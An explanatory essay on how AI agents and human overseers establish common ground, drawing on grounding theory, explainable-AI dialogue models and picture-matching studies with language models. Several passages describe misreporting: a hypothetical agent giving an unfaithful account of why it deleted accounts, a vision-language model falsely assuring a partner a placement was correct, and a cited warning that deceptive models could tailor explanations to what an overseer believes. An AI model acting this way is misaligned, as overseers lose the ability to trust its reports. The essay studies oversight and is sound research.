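# Establishing common ground between AI systems and their human overseers

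## What common ground is and why an overseer needs it

Common ground is the information that people in a conversation take to be true and believe the others take to be true as well. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers use the idea to explain how people understand one another even when their sentences leave out a great deal. It matters for AI because people now judge much of the work of AI systems by reading what those systems write about it, and these accounts help only readers who understand the words in the sense the system used them.

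Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to tidy its user database. The agent reports that it "removed the unused accounts". The administrator who has to sign off the work takes "unused" to mean that nobody ever logged in. The agent meant any account with no login in the past 90 days, including those of a seasonal worker who is due back in spring and an auditor who logs in once a year. The administrator finds the report clear and approves the work. Neither notices the misunderstanding, and they could go on using the word differently for months.

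The administrator is an overseer, the person who must judge an AI system's work or conduct and can approve, correct or stop it. The agent is the explainer. If the administrator had questioned it about the accounts to judge its work, their exchange would have been an oversight dialogue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to mitigate its risks. The paper argues that intervening requires both control and enough understanding to recognise that action is needed. The administrator has the control, since she could restore every account from a backup, but she doesn't realise that she lacks the understanding.

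Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and requires providers to supply those systems in a form that lets overseers interpret the output correctly. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### What the parties share and what they think they share

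Two people can both know something without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had sent one email to both of them, her visit would have been common ground.

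Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives the standard definition. A proposition is common belief in a group if all of them believe it, all believe that all believe it, and so on indefinitely. In the simplest conversations, common ground is just common belief, though people can also accept an assumption for the sake of the conversation without believing it. A speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief. Alice's presuppositions may differ from Bob's or from what the two actually share, but only if at least one of them has a false belief. The administrator, for example, falsely believes it is common belief that "unused" means never logged into.

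An important consequence of this logic for oversight is that two parties can have a gap in their common ground while each is confident that there is none. Stalnaker assumes that individuals have insight into their own beliefs, so someone who does not believe *p* believes that she does not. Groups lack this insight: if *p* is common belief, then it is common belief that *p* is common belief, but if *p* is not common belief, the members may not notice.

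It is hard to see how anyone could check an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions in the first four levels alone for two people, and more than 11,000 for ten. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a finite substitute in 1969. A proposition is common ground if there is some basis, such as a spoken agreement, that meets three conditions: each party has the basis, the basis indicates to each that they all have it, and it indicates the proposition to each. The accounts case fails the third condition. The basis is the agent's message, which both sides have, and each has every reason to suppose that the other has it too, but it indicates one proposition to the administrator and another to the agent.

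Much of the common ground between colleagues comes from belonging to the same trade. Two administrators at the same firm may well share a working sense of "unused" before they speak. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a chatbot has no such membership and no biography, so a nuclear physicist talking to one must wonder which technical terms are safe to use. For an overseer's purposes, it is enough that the system's answers and actions follow one reading of a word rather than another, whether or not the model has beliefs.

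### How a conversation adds to common ground

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" for the work people do together to establish that a listener has understood what a speaker meant. AI researchers also use the word for linking words to the physical world, as when a robot connects "cup" with what its camera picks up, and for tying a system's answers to documents or databases. Only the conversational sense concerns whether two parties mean the same thing. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (Jokinen and Traum, 2026), which discusses conversational grounding alongside knowledge grounding and multimodal grounding, gives an example of unreliable information in which a list of restaurants supposedly on the Tokyo waterfront referred to restaurants in San Francisco. A user could understand every line of that list exactly as the system used it and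 still be wrong about where the restaurants are.

The usual model of the process comes from *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), which argues that a speaker can't add to common ground just by uttering the right sentence. A contribution has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person presents an utterance, assuming that strong enough evidence from the partner will show that the partner has understood. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of understanding, assuming that the speaker will take it as such.

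One of their examples comes from a corpus of recorded British conversations. A man asks how much Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", he repeats the question, and the partner says "oh, only Friday and Monday". By saying "oh", the partner claims to have understood. The answer supports that claim because it fits a question about days off. A reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have revealed a misunderstanding. Even after these four turns, the matter is settled only once the first man lets the answer stand.

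Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence, graded roughly from weakest to strongest. The table applies them to the accounts.

| Evidence of understanding | What the administrator might do | Would it expose the mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Read the report to the end | No |
| Starting the relevant next contribution | Give the agent its next task | Only if that task turns on the difference |
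| Acknowledgement | Reply "OK, thanks" | No |
| Demonstration of what she understood | Reply "So everyone who has ever logged in still has an account" | Yes, if the agent checks the reply against what it did |
| Verbatim display | Reply "You removed the unused accounts" | No |

The bottom row shows a limit of the ranking. Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that someone spoke, noticing, hearing the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant by them. Repeating the words back is excellent evidence of correct hearing, which is what matters for a telephone number. It is poor evidence of understanding when the problem is the sense of a word, because both parties can repeat "unused" and mean different things by it. For an overseer, a paraphrase is better evidence, especially when it commits her to a claim about a case on which the two readings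 would disagree.

### Why people settle for less than certainty

Every acceptance is itself an utterance that the other party has to understand, so even an "uh huh" would need its own acceptance, and so on without end. Clark and Schaefer suggest that people escape this regress because they expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. For example, when a librarian says "F six two", the caller repeats it, the librarian says "yes", and the caller says only "thanks very much" and moves on. This explains how people stop but doesn't show that they have reached certainty, and a result from computer science suggests that they cannot.

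Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, study groups of computers in which each computer can act only on what it has received. They write E*p* for "everyone knows *p*", E²*p* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *p*", and C*p*, common knowledge, for the whole infinite series. A puzzle about muddy children shows that the levels make a practical difference. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already knew what he announced, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because her own face might have been clean. After the announcement, she can infer from Bob's "no" to the first question that he sees mud on her, so she can answer "yes" to the second.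 If the father had instead told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

In the coordinated-attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, nobody can make a public announcement. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. If the messenger gets through, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. If B's confirmation gets through, A knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds one more level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but whoever sent the last message never knows whether it arrived.

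Sending more messengers does not help. Suppose that some plan always worked, and take the case where the generals attack after the fewest deliveries. The sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had not. The other general would then have to attack too, since a working plan never sends one army alone. But then they would attack after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The only exception would be an attack after no messages at all, which is ruled out because the generals began with no plan to attack. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that nobody can attain common knowledge by communicating where communication is not guaranteed. *Common knowledge revisited* restates that, under any correct plan, the attack is common knowledge whenever it takes place.

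Strictly, the theorem is about messages that may not arrive. Most of an overseer's messages do arrive, but the agent may misunderstand them. The analogy holds to the extent that she can confirm what a word means only by using more words, which the agent may also misunderstand. Halpern and Moses also ask when it is safe to act *as if* something were common knowledge. Roughly, it is safe when nothing the parties will ever encounter could contradict the assumption. The administrator's assumption fails that test because she will discover it is wrong when the auditor tries to log in.

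People aim instead for the grounding criterion, which Clark and Schaefer state as a mutual belief that the partners have understood the contributor "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". How strict the criterion is depends on those purposes. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the operator's number back more than 70% of the time, whereas hardly anyone repeats gossip back. Two partners may also set different criteria. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may go on testing him long after the boy is satisfied. An overseer is usually in the father's position because she answers for the consequences, and an irreversible deletion calls for a stricter criterion than a change of font.

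Written communication discourages people from checking that they understand each other. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the effort both parties spend on reaching understanding, and that the effort a given technique takes depends on the medium. Face to face, a puzzled look takes almost no effort. In email, a reader can go back over the text, but the writer can't see a puzzled look or hear hesitation, and every question requires a full message and a wait. A busy overseer reading a fluent written report therefore has a strong incentive to type "OK" instead of asking questions.

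### Repair

Repair is one or more turns that fix a misunderstanding or a failure to understand. Speakers often start and complete a repair themselves, breaking off mid-sentence to correct what they said, and Clark and Schaefer note that this usually takes the pair the least effort. In other cases, the listener signals a problem and the speaker fixes it.

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, looked for exchanges of this second kind in informal conversation in 12 languages from 8 families, including Argentine Sign Language. They counted 2,053 in 48.5 hours, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Listeners in every language had the same three ways to start such an exchange. An open request ("Huh?") doesn't specify the problem and typically gets a repetition. A restricted request ("Who?") asks about one part of the utterance. A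 restricted offer ("She had a boy?") gives an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Listeners tended to choose the most specific form they could, even though "huh?" would have been less work for them.

The choice of question would matter a great deal for the administrator. "Sorry?" would probably get her the same sentence again, and "Which accounts?" might get her a list. "The ones nobody ever logged into?" would state her own interpretation, which the agent could then reject. But she has no reason to ask any of these, because she hasn't noticed a problem. Dingemanse and colleagues counted only problems that a listener noticed, so we can infer little from the high rate of repair about how many go unnoticed.

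Speakers get a later chance to correct a misunderstanding when the reply shows how the listener understood them. In one of Clark and Schaefer's transcripts, someone asks who "evaluates" a property. His partner takes the word in a different sense and names the building society's surveyor, and the questioner objects that he meant the person who decides the asking price. Such repairs depend on someone following through, which may not happen in written exchanges. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, Reddit users commonly start repairs but often leave them uncompleted.

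### Three ways for an explanation to fail

Language models, which now write most such explanations, compute with numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar lists. The model passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. An activation is the list that represents the model's internal state at one point in this computation. From the last activations, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces the word "unused" in a report, and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that it matches the test that selected the accounts, let alone the idea a reader takes from the word.

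Clark and Schaefer give an example that separates two of the failures an overseer may face. Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job, but Bob may think she is talking about Diane. Ann and Bob would then have different referents, the things that a word or phrase picks out. The agent and the administrator would have the same problem if the report had mentioned "the test accounts" and each had a different server in mind. They would agree on what a test account is, and a list of names would clear up the misunderstanding.

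Bob may instead have the right woman in mind but think that she is leaving her husband. Here the two people attach different concepts to one word, as the administrator and the agent do with "unused". A list of names is a less reliable fix for this. If every account that the agent deleted this month happened never to have had a login, the administrator could check the whole list, find nothing wrong, and still be wrong about next month's. The difference shows up only with an account that one concept covers and the other doesn't, such as one with a single login two years ago. People who discover such a difference often agree on a wording for the rest of the conversation, which psychologists call a conceptual pact.

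An overseer can perfectly understand an explanation that is unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what actually produced the output. Suppose the agent writes that it removed every account with no login for 90 days, and the administrator takes this exactly as written, but the agent actually selected accounts whose names contained "temp", most of which had also been idle. They agree on what the explanation means, so there is no misunderstanding to repair. Further questions may only bring more statements of the same kind, which is one reason dialogue is limited as evidence of meaning. To catch the error, the administrator would have to compare the explanation with something other than the agent's words, for instance by checking whether an account with an ordinary name that had been idle for a year still existed.

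## How people and machines hold explanatory conversations

People seldom explain things in one go. The listener asks questions and raises objections, and the explainer adjusts what they say next. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, has mostly produced one-off explanations, such as a list of factors or a picture with the important regions highlighted. Researchers who wanted to make these explanations conversational had to work out which turns an explanatory conversation contains. We can use their models to see whether, and at which turns, anyone checks that the listener has understood.

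### The turns of an explanation

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built the model in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* from 398 explanation dialogues: 145 from Supreme Court transcripts, 118 from journalists' interviews, 85 from conversations with chatbots and 50 from Reddit question-and-answer sessions. They labelled each stretch of text by hand, for instance as a why question, an explanation or an acknowledgement. Then they grouped the labels and drew a diagram of states and the moves between them. "Grounded" in the title refers to grounded theory, a method of deriving a theory from labelled data, not to grounding between speakers.

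Suppose the administrator asks why the agent removed the auditor's account. The dialogue is now in the state "question stated". The agent can ask her to clarify the question, or it can explain that the account was unused. If she then asks a follow-up question, the agent explains further, and the dialogue returns to the point it had reached before she asked. If she objects that the auditor does use the account, she opens an argument inside the explanation, and the agent either concedes the point or presents a counter-argument before they return to explaining. If she acknowledges the explanation, the agent may acknowledge that in turn, and the dialogue closes. The dialogue can also close right after the explanation, without a reply from her.

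In the model by Madumal and colleagues, only the listener's acknowledgement confirms that she has understood. In an earlier model by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, the explanation is followed by a separate examination that tests whether it succeeded. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts, and they treat the listener's acknowledgement as the examination. An "OK" of this kind is weak evidence that she understood, and people often leave out even that. In five of the six types of dialogue, the most common ending was an explanation, although the listener may have acknowledged earlier ones. Madumal and colleagues model dialogues that end this way without the acceptance phase and assume that the listener understood.

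Follow-up questions and objections can be better evidence. An objection such as "But the auditor logged in last June" would immediately reveal the mismatch over "unused". The listener needs a reason to object, though, and the chatbot conversations in the collection contained hardly any argument.

To test the model, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes, with help from a program that predicted the opponent's plans from his moves and eye movements. It was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden researcher turned the predictions into chat messages while the players believed they were talking to a machine. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the model. In the other five, moves overlapped in ways the model doesn't allow, as when a player asked a question and began an argument without waiting for the answer.

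The figure of 96 is less impressive than it looks because the hidden researcher followed the model's rules and ended any dialogue in which a player broke them. It also concerns only the order of the turns. In one dialogue, the agent predicts that the opponent will extend his route to Kansas City. The player asks about Pittsburgh, and the agent answers that the opponent keeps looking at the path from there to Houston. The player replies that the opponent is going to El Paso, and the agent agrees. This dialogue is valid even though its only acknowledgement comes from the agent.

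### Reasons with a missing premise

Berman's (2026) doctoral thesis from the University of Gothenburg, *What do you base that conclusion on?*, looks more closely at what people put into their explanations. It opens with a tool that the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020 to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. Caseworkers see ten factors that influenced the prediction, such as the person's city, but not how each one affected it, so they can't tell whether living in Malmö raised or lowered the predicted chance of finding work.

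Berman studied conversations in which medical experts explained their judgements in clinical settings without AI, and others in which lay people explained personality assessments they had made with AI assistance in an experiment. He then rewrote them as conversations between a person and an AI system, a procedure he calls dialogue distillation. Each rewritten conversation shows what an AI system would have to be able to do to replace the human explainer.

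He found that people often explain a judgement by arguing for it, with a claim and supporting premises, and that they often leave out a premise. A surgeon might advise against an operation "because you smoke" and rely on the patient to supply the rule that smoking slows healing. Such an argument, called an enthymeme, saves effort but works only if the listener supplies the premise the speaker had in mind. The agent's explanation, "I removed it because nobody had logged in since May", is also an enthymeme, so the administrator has to guess the rule behind it. She might guess a limit of 90 days or six months without a login, or that the agent made an exception.

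An AI explainer that imitates people will therefore leave premises out, and its designers need some assurance that users will fill the gaps correctly. Berman provides this for generalised linear models, statistical models that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a prediction. His method extracts the facts that support a prediction and the general rules that connect those facts to it. He proves that, under certain assumptions, an explanation that leaves out one of these still invites only inferences that match the model's reasoning. Orthopaedic surgeons who tried the method in a design workshop on spinal surgery found the explanations informative and interpreted them correctly. The workshop is early evidence, but the proof is a stronger check than further conversation would be, because it compares the explanation with the model's own weights. The proof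 doesn't carry over to language models, which have billions of weights and no short list of inputs that each count for or against an answer.

The thesis also describes how people handle questions they can't answer as asked. They point out that no answer is available or that the question rests on a false assumption. Berman includes both strategies in a formal framework for managing dialogue. An AI explainer would badly need to be able to point out false assumptions. Suppose the administrator asks why the agent removed accounts that nobody had ever logged into, when some of the removed accounts did have logins. If the agent answers "to free up licences", it leaves her false assumption uncorrected. It should tell her that some of the accounts had logins. But if she asks only why it removed the unused accounts, the agent can't tell from her question that she has misunderstood.

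### What follow-up questions add

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, measured how much a conversation adds to a static explanation. They showed 120 participants pictures that three image classifiers had labelled, along with explanations that marked the regions each classifier had relied on. The explanations were images produced by two standard techniques, LIME and Grad-CAM. Participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures, and because all three gave the same labels, they could judge only from the explanations. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, for example, the best classifier relied on the head and body, while a worse one also relied on the background.

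Half the participants then chatted about the explanations with a human expert whom they believed to be an AI system, another Wizard of Oz design. The other half reread the explanations for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test and rated their understanding and trust again on seven-point scales.

| Technique and activity | Chose the right classifier | Self-rated understanding | Trust in the explanations |
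|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, chat | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, chat | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

The conversations clearly helped. But afterwards the LIME group still chose the wrong classifier 47% of the time, compared with 8% for the Grad-CAM group, even though the two groups rated their own understanding almost equally (5.30 for LIME and 5.43 for Grad-CAM). Trust also rose by nearly the same amount in both. An overseer who relies on her own sense of having understood could easily overestimate her understanding, as the LIME group did.

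Zhang and colleagues counted 397 questions in the 60 conversations. Most were about the basics of machine learning and of the explanation techniques, so much of the benefit may have come from background that a specialist would already have had. The readers had written descriptions of the classifier, the technique and the explanation but could not ask anyone for more, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the conversation itself and how much from the extra information. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately chose pictures for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations. The experts knew the subject and answered honestly. An AI system can now take the expert's place in the conversation, but the study gives no reason to assume that its answers about itself would be as reliable.

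### Arguing until the conclusion follows

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses logic to define more exactly what an explanatory conversation is supposed to achieve. The explainer and the listener each have a knowledge base, a finite set of logical statements. The listener's knowledge base holds what she thinks the explainer knows, which may differ from what she believes herself. The explainer has reached a conclusion that doesn't follow from the listener's statements, and the dialogue is meant to change those statements until it does.

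The dialogue allows four moves. The listener can *query* a statement, and the explainer can *support* it with an argument, which is a minimal, consistent set of statements from which the queried statement follows. Either participant can *refute* a statement with an argument that contradicts it. Both can also say *understand*, and the dialogue ends when the listener says it.

In this example, the agent has deleted Priya's account. The letter *d* stands for "the agent deletes the account", *i* for "nobody has logged in for 90 days", *s* for "Priya is on the staff" and *f* for "Priya left in March". An arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

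- The agent's knowledge base: *i*, *i* → *d*, *f*, *f* → ¬*s*
- The administrator's picture of it: *s*, *s* → ¬*d*

As the administrator understands it, the agent should have kept the account. She queries *d*, and the agent supports it with *i* (nobody has logged in for 90 days) and *i* → *d* (the agent deletes such accounts). She refutes this with *s* (Priya is on the staff) and *s* → ¬*d* (the agent keeps staff accounts). The agent refutes *s* with *f* (Priya left in March) and *f* → ¬*s* (if she left, she isn't on the staff). The logic would allow a few more objections, but suppose the administrator stops here and says "understand".

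She then updates her picture, starting with the agent's latest argument and removing as little as she can of whatever conflicts with it. Adding *f* and *f* → ¬*s* forces her to drop *s*. The deletion still doesn't follow, so she also adds *i* and *i* → *d*, which imply it. Vasileiou and colleagues want her to understand the decision from the agent's point of view, even if she still thinks that 90 days is a foolish rule.

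They prove that every such dialogue ends, since the knowledge bases are finite and nobody may repeat a move. They also prove that every dialogue that ends is successful. This second result follows almost directly from how the update works, because the agent has stated premises that entail its conclusion and the listener adds as many of them as she needs.

Suppose the agent had given a vaguer argument: the account was unused (*u*), and it deletes unused accounts (*u* → *d*). The administrator takes *u* to mean that nobody ever logged in. She adds both statements, derives *d* and has no objection. Under the theorem, this is a success, because the logic has only one symbol, *u*, for two concepts. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes no miscommunication occurs. The "understand" move doesn't guard against this either. A listener may make it only when she has no queries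 or counter-arguments left, and someone who has misunderstood without noticing has none.

They also tried the approach on 97 people, who had to find out why a household robot had no internet connection. One group got a single explanation, while the other could choose from four prepared questions. On a four-question comprehension test, the first group averaged 0.30 correct answers and the second 2.60. Each question had four options, so guessing would average 1 correct answer. The first group scored far below that, which suggests that the single explanation left out most of what the test covered or led people to wrong answers. The comparison therefore doesn't reliably show how much the dialogue itself contributed.

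### Explainers that keep track of the listener

An explainer could also judge for itself how well the listener has understood. Mavrina and Kopp (2023), in *Predicting grounding state for adaptive explanation generation in analogical problem-solving*, describe a tutoring agent that does this while telling stories that share a solution. In one, an army has to split into small groups to cross a minefield. The agent then helps the user apply the idea to a medical problem. For each idea, it keeps an estimate between 0 and 1 of how well the user has grasped it. At first every value is equally likely, so the average is 0.5. If the user can't name the idea, the average falls to 0.33. If the user says "okay" after the agent explains it, the average rises only to 0.5, and the agent explains the idea again the next time it comes up. If the user states the idea in her own words, the agent sets the estimate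 to "high" and next time asks her to find the idea in a new story.

This rule treats acknowledgement as weaker evidence than demonstration, a distinction missing from Madumal's and Vasileiou's models. Mavrina and Kopp had tried the agent only on themselves. They also concede that it takes every "okay" as a sign of understanding, even when the user means only that she heard.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, take this idea much further. They propose that a language model should build a mental model of its user during a conversation, covering what she knows and where she is confused, and use it to help her form a better mental model of the language model. It should also volunteer explanations. For example, a chess system might learn that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then set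 her puzzles slightly beyond her level. This is a position paper, and its examples are hypothetical.

The administrator doesn't know what to ask, so it would help her if the agent volunteered explanations. An agent with a good model of her might tell her that it counts an account as "unused" after 90 days without a login, and that this includes the auditor's account. It would have to recognise that she was likely to understand the word differently.

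All of this requires a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues warn that their approach may miss important behaviours of deceptive or misaligned models, and they think inspecting a model's internals directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. Even a cooperative model often has little insight into why it behaves as it does, so it could unintentionally teach the user something false. The better a deceptive model knows what an overseer believes, the more easily it could choose words that she will accept. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, and compare its explanations with the changes they made. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence that it doesn't control.

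Conversational explanations are hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method. Researchers can show the same heatmap to a hundred people and compare the results, but in a conversation each reply changes the next explanation. Different people therefore get different explanations, and it is hard to tell whether a better result came from the method or the user. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They suggest measuring what people can do afterwards, such as whether they debug a model faster, improve their chess rating or predict the system's behaviour in new cases.

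One proposal is to have other language models play the user in quick, cheap tests during development. That could hide the misunderstandings that matter to an overseer. A simulated administrator trained on much the same text as the agent might well, like the agent, take "unused" to mean 90 days without a login, so the test would reveal no problem.

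## Picture-matching experiments on agreeing what a phrase refers to

The administrator and the agent didn't notice their misunderstanding over "unused" because nothing in their exchange recorded which accounts each of them had in mind. In picture-matching experiments, however, the researcher knows which picture the speaker is describing and sees which one the listener picks, so a misunderstanding usually shows up as a wrong choice. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s to study how two people agree on what a phrase refers to, and AI researchers now run them with language models as speaker, listener or both.

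### How two people settle on a phrase

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated two students on either side of an opaque screen. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes and have no obvious names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in that order. Pairs who repeat this task with the same figures need far fewer words. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a pair who used 54 words and six turns on one figure in the first trial. They needed only two turns by the third trial, with 11 words, and by the sixth they needed two turns and four words.

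Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that in conversation, a phrase used to refer to something is only a proposal, which the listener can accept or reject. They wanted this view to replace what they call the literary model of reference, in which a speaker picks a phrase as if writing for a distant reader and the listener's reactions have no effect on it. (An agent that files a written report is in this position.) A man who says "the dog that just barked" assumes that his partner can see the animal as a dog that barked, and that the description singles it out given what they already share. If she replies "That's a toy, not a dog", she rejects the first assumption. If she asks "Which one?", she accepts the first but rejects the second. The two then repair, expand or replace the phrase until both accept it. As with other utterances, letting the conversation continue counts as acceptance.

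Speakers often seek agreement on a phrase while they are still saying it. In one quoted exchange, a speaker asks about "the small blue cap we talked about before?" with a rising tone and waits for a yes. He then gives a longer description in instalments, pausing for his partner to confirm the first part before he adds the rest. Listeners contribute wording too. When a man gets stuck after "That tree has, uh, uh", his partner supplies "tentworms" and he adopts it.

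In a 1996 paper, the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called the outcome of such a negotiation a conceptual pact. Phrases for the same object vary much more between pairs than within a pair. A pact therefore belongs to the pair that made it, unlike a dictionary meaning, which every speaker of the language can use. An administrator who agrees with one agent that "dormant" means 90 days without a login can't assume that another agent will use the word that way. A pact can also outlast its purpose. Two people who say "the brown loafer" to tell one shoe from several others may go on saying it when only one shoe is left.

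### Four rounds with twelve baskets

Zeng, Li and colleagues at Stony Brook University (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested whether a current AI model makes such pacts. An LVLM, or large vision-language model, is a language model that takes images as well as text. The team replaced the tangrams with photographs of baskets and the screen with a text chat. The director saw 12 baskets in a target order and described them one at a time. The matcher had the same 12 and some extras, so that the last basket couldn't be identified by elimination. (The task description gives four extras, for 16 baskets in all, but the AI matcher's prompt has 18 numbered candidates.) Both could send as many messages as they liked. They kept their roles for four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time, and saw their results after every round.

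The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the two roles. The human participants knew their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

| Director → matcher | Pairs | Accuracy | Words per round | Turns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human → human | 32 | 80% at first, over 90% by round 4 | Fewest; down by about 75 a round | Down by about 4 a round |
| Human → AI | 22 | Lowest of the four at first; no significant change | Most in every round; no significant change | Most in every round; down by about 6 a round |
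| AI → human | 17 | 85% at first, then down by about 15 points a round | About twice as many as human pairs; no significant change | About as many as human pairs at first; no significant change |
| AI → AI | 18 | 92% at first, 77% by round 4 | 1,355 at first, 1,384 by round 4 | 29.5 at first, 28.4 by round 4 |

The human pairs behaved like those in the older experiments. One pair considered several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and had settled on "scary rodent" by the third, using words the matcher had contributed. The pair finished all four rounds in 28 minutes with two errors, both in the first round.

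The pairing of an AI director with a human matcher most resembles an AI system explaining its work to an overseer, and its accuracy fell the most steeply. Accuracy started near 85%, and a loss of 15 points a round would bring it to about 40% by round four, or roughly five baskets in twelve. First-round accuracy did not predict this fall, since the AI directors began at least as well as the human ones. An overseer who found an agent's descriptions clear in one short exchange could easily trust the agent too much later on.

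Zeng and colleagues found two apparent causes. After the first round, the AI director sometimes began describing baskets in the wrong order, so the matcher put the wrong basket in the slot even when the description was perfect. The director also kept changing its wording, adding new words in rounds three and four that the matcher didn't need. Only the second problem is a failure to form a pact, since the first looks more like losing track of the order. The published averages don't separate the two.

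When people directed the AI, they did much of the extra work. One director, describing a rabbit-shaped basket, took up the AI's detail about its "little feet" in later rounds, but the AI kept adding "red eyes" to its replies after he had dropped that detail. In the survey afterwards, people rated an AI partner's understanding at about 2.5 out of 5 when they directed it and 3.2 when it directed them. Those with human partners gave ratings above 4.5. So the participants with AI partners noticed that something was wrong, unlike the administrator.

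### Why shared words don't prove a pact

Zeng and colleagues measured how far directors reused their earlier wording. Let *T*ᵢ be the content words in the description of a basket in round *i*, counting repeats. The overlap with the previous round is

overlapᵢ = |*T*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *T*ᵢ| ÷ |*T*ᵢ|

or the share of the current words that also occurred last time. In round three, the director with the rabbit wrote "the rabbit basket with red eyes looking into the camera, with feet". In round four he wrote "the front facing rabbit with feet". The second description has four content words (front, facing, rabbit, feet), and two of them occurred in the first, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If he had written only "rabbit with feet", it would have been 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

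A director who repeats the same 30 words in every round also scores 1 for overlap. The AI pairs came close to doing this. Their overlap stayed at about 0.6, a little above the human pairs' 0.5 or so, but they used about 37 content words per basket in both round one and round four. The human pairs reused part of a description and dropped the rest. Zeng and colleagues therefore count overlap as a sign of a pact only when the descriptions also get shorter.

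Even short, stable wording would not show that a pair agreed on what a phrase referred to, because the measure leaves out what the matcher does. In some AI pairs, the director repeated an expression that had worked in an earlier round, but the matcher placed the wrong basket. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, also warn that a language model may repeat a phrase simply because it occurs earlier in the text, without any shared plan or goal. Their benchmark is a puzzle that a person and an AI have to solve together, keeping track of its changing state and correcting errors as they go. They look for common ground both in the partners' words and in whether their actions fit together. In a first study with GPT-4.1, they reproduced several findings about human pairs but also saw clear differences.

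The puzzle measures something closer to what the administrator needs than any count of shared words could. If she and the agent both write "unused" in every message, their overlap on that word is perfect, even if they mean different things by it.

### Repairs that didn't last

In one dialogue that Zeng and colleagues print, an AI director describes a bucket-shaped basket with a dark handle. The human matcher replies that two baskets fit and asks for more detail. The AI explains that it means the darker one with the narrower band under the rim, and the matcher places it correctly. This is a textbook repair, in which the listener identifies the problem and the speaker supplies the detail needed to tell the two baskets apart.

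In round two, the AI nearly repeated its original description. The matcher had to ask about the band again, then about its position, then about tan rings on the body and a zigzag pattern, before placing the basket correctly a second time. In round three, the AI described a cat-shaped basket instead. In round four, it described a basket the matcher had already placed, and when the matcher objected, it answered "Got it" and assured him that the placement was correct.

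A human pair who struggled over the same two baskets could later refer to "the one we worked hard on last time". The AI had the full conversation in its input, but its later descriptions didn't use what the repair had established. Some human matchers who asked questions early on appeared to conclude that their partner couldn't help, and stopped asking. If an overseer stopped asking for the same reason, fewer problems would be visible in the transcript.

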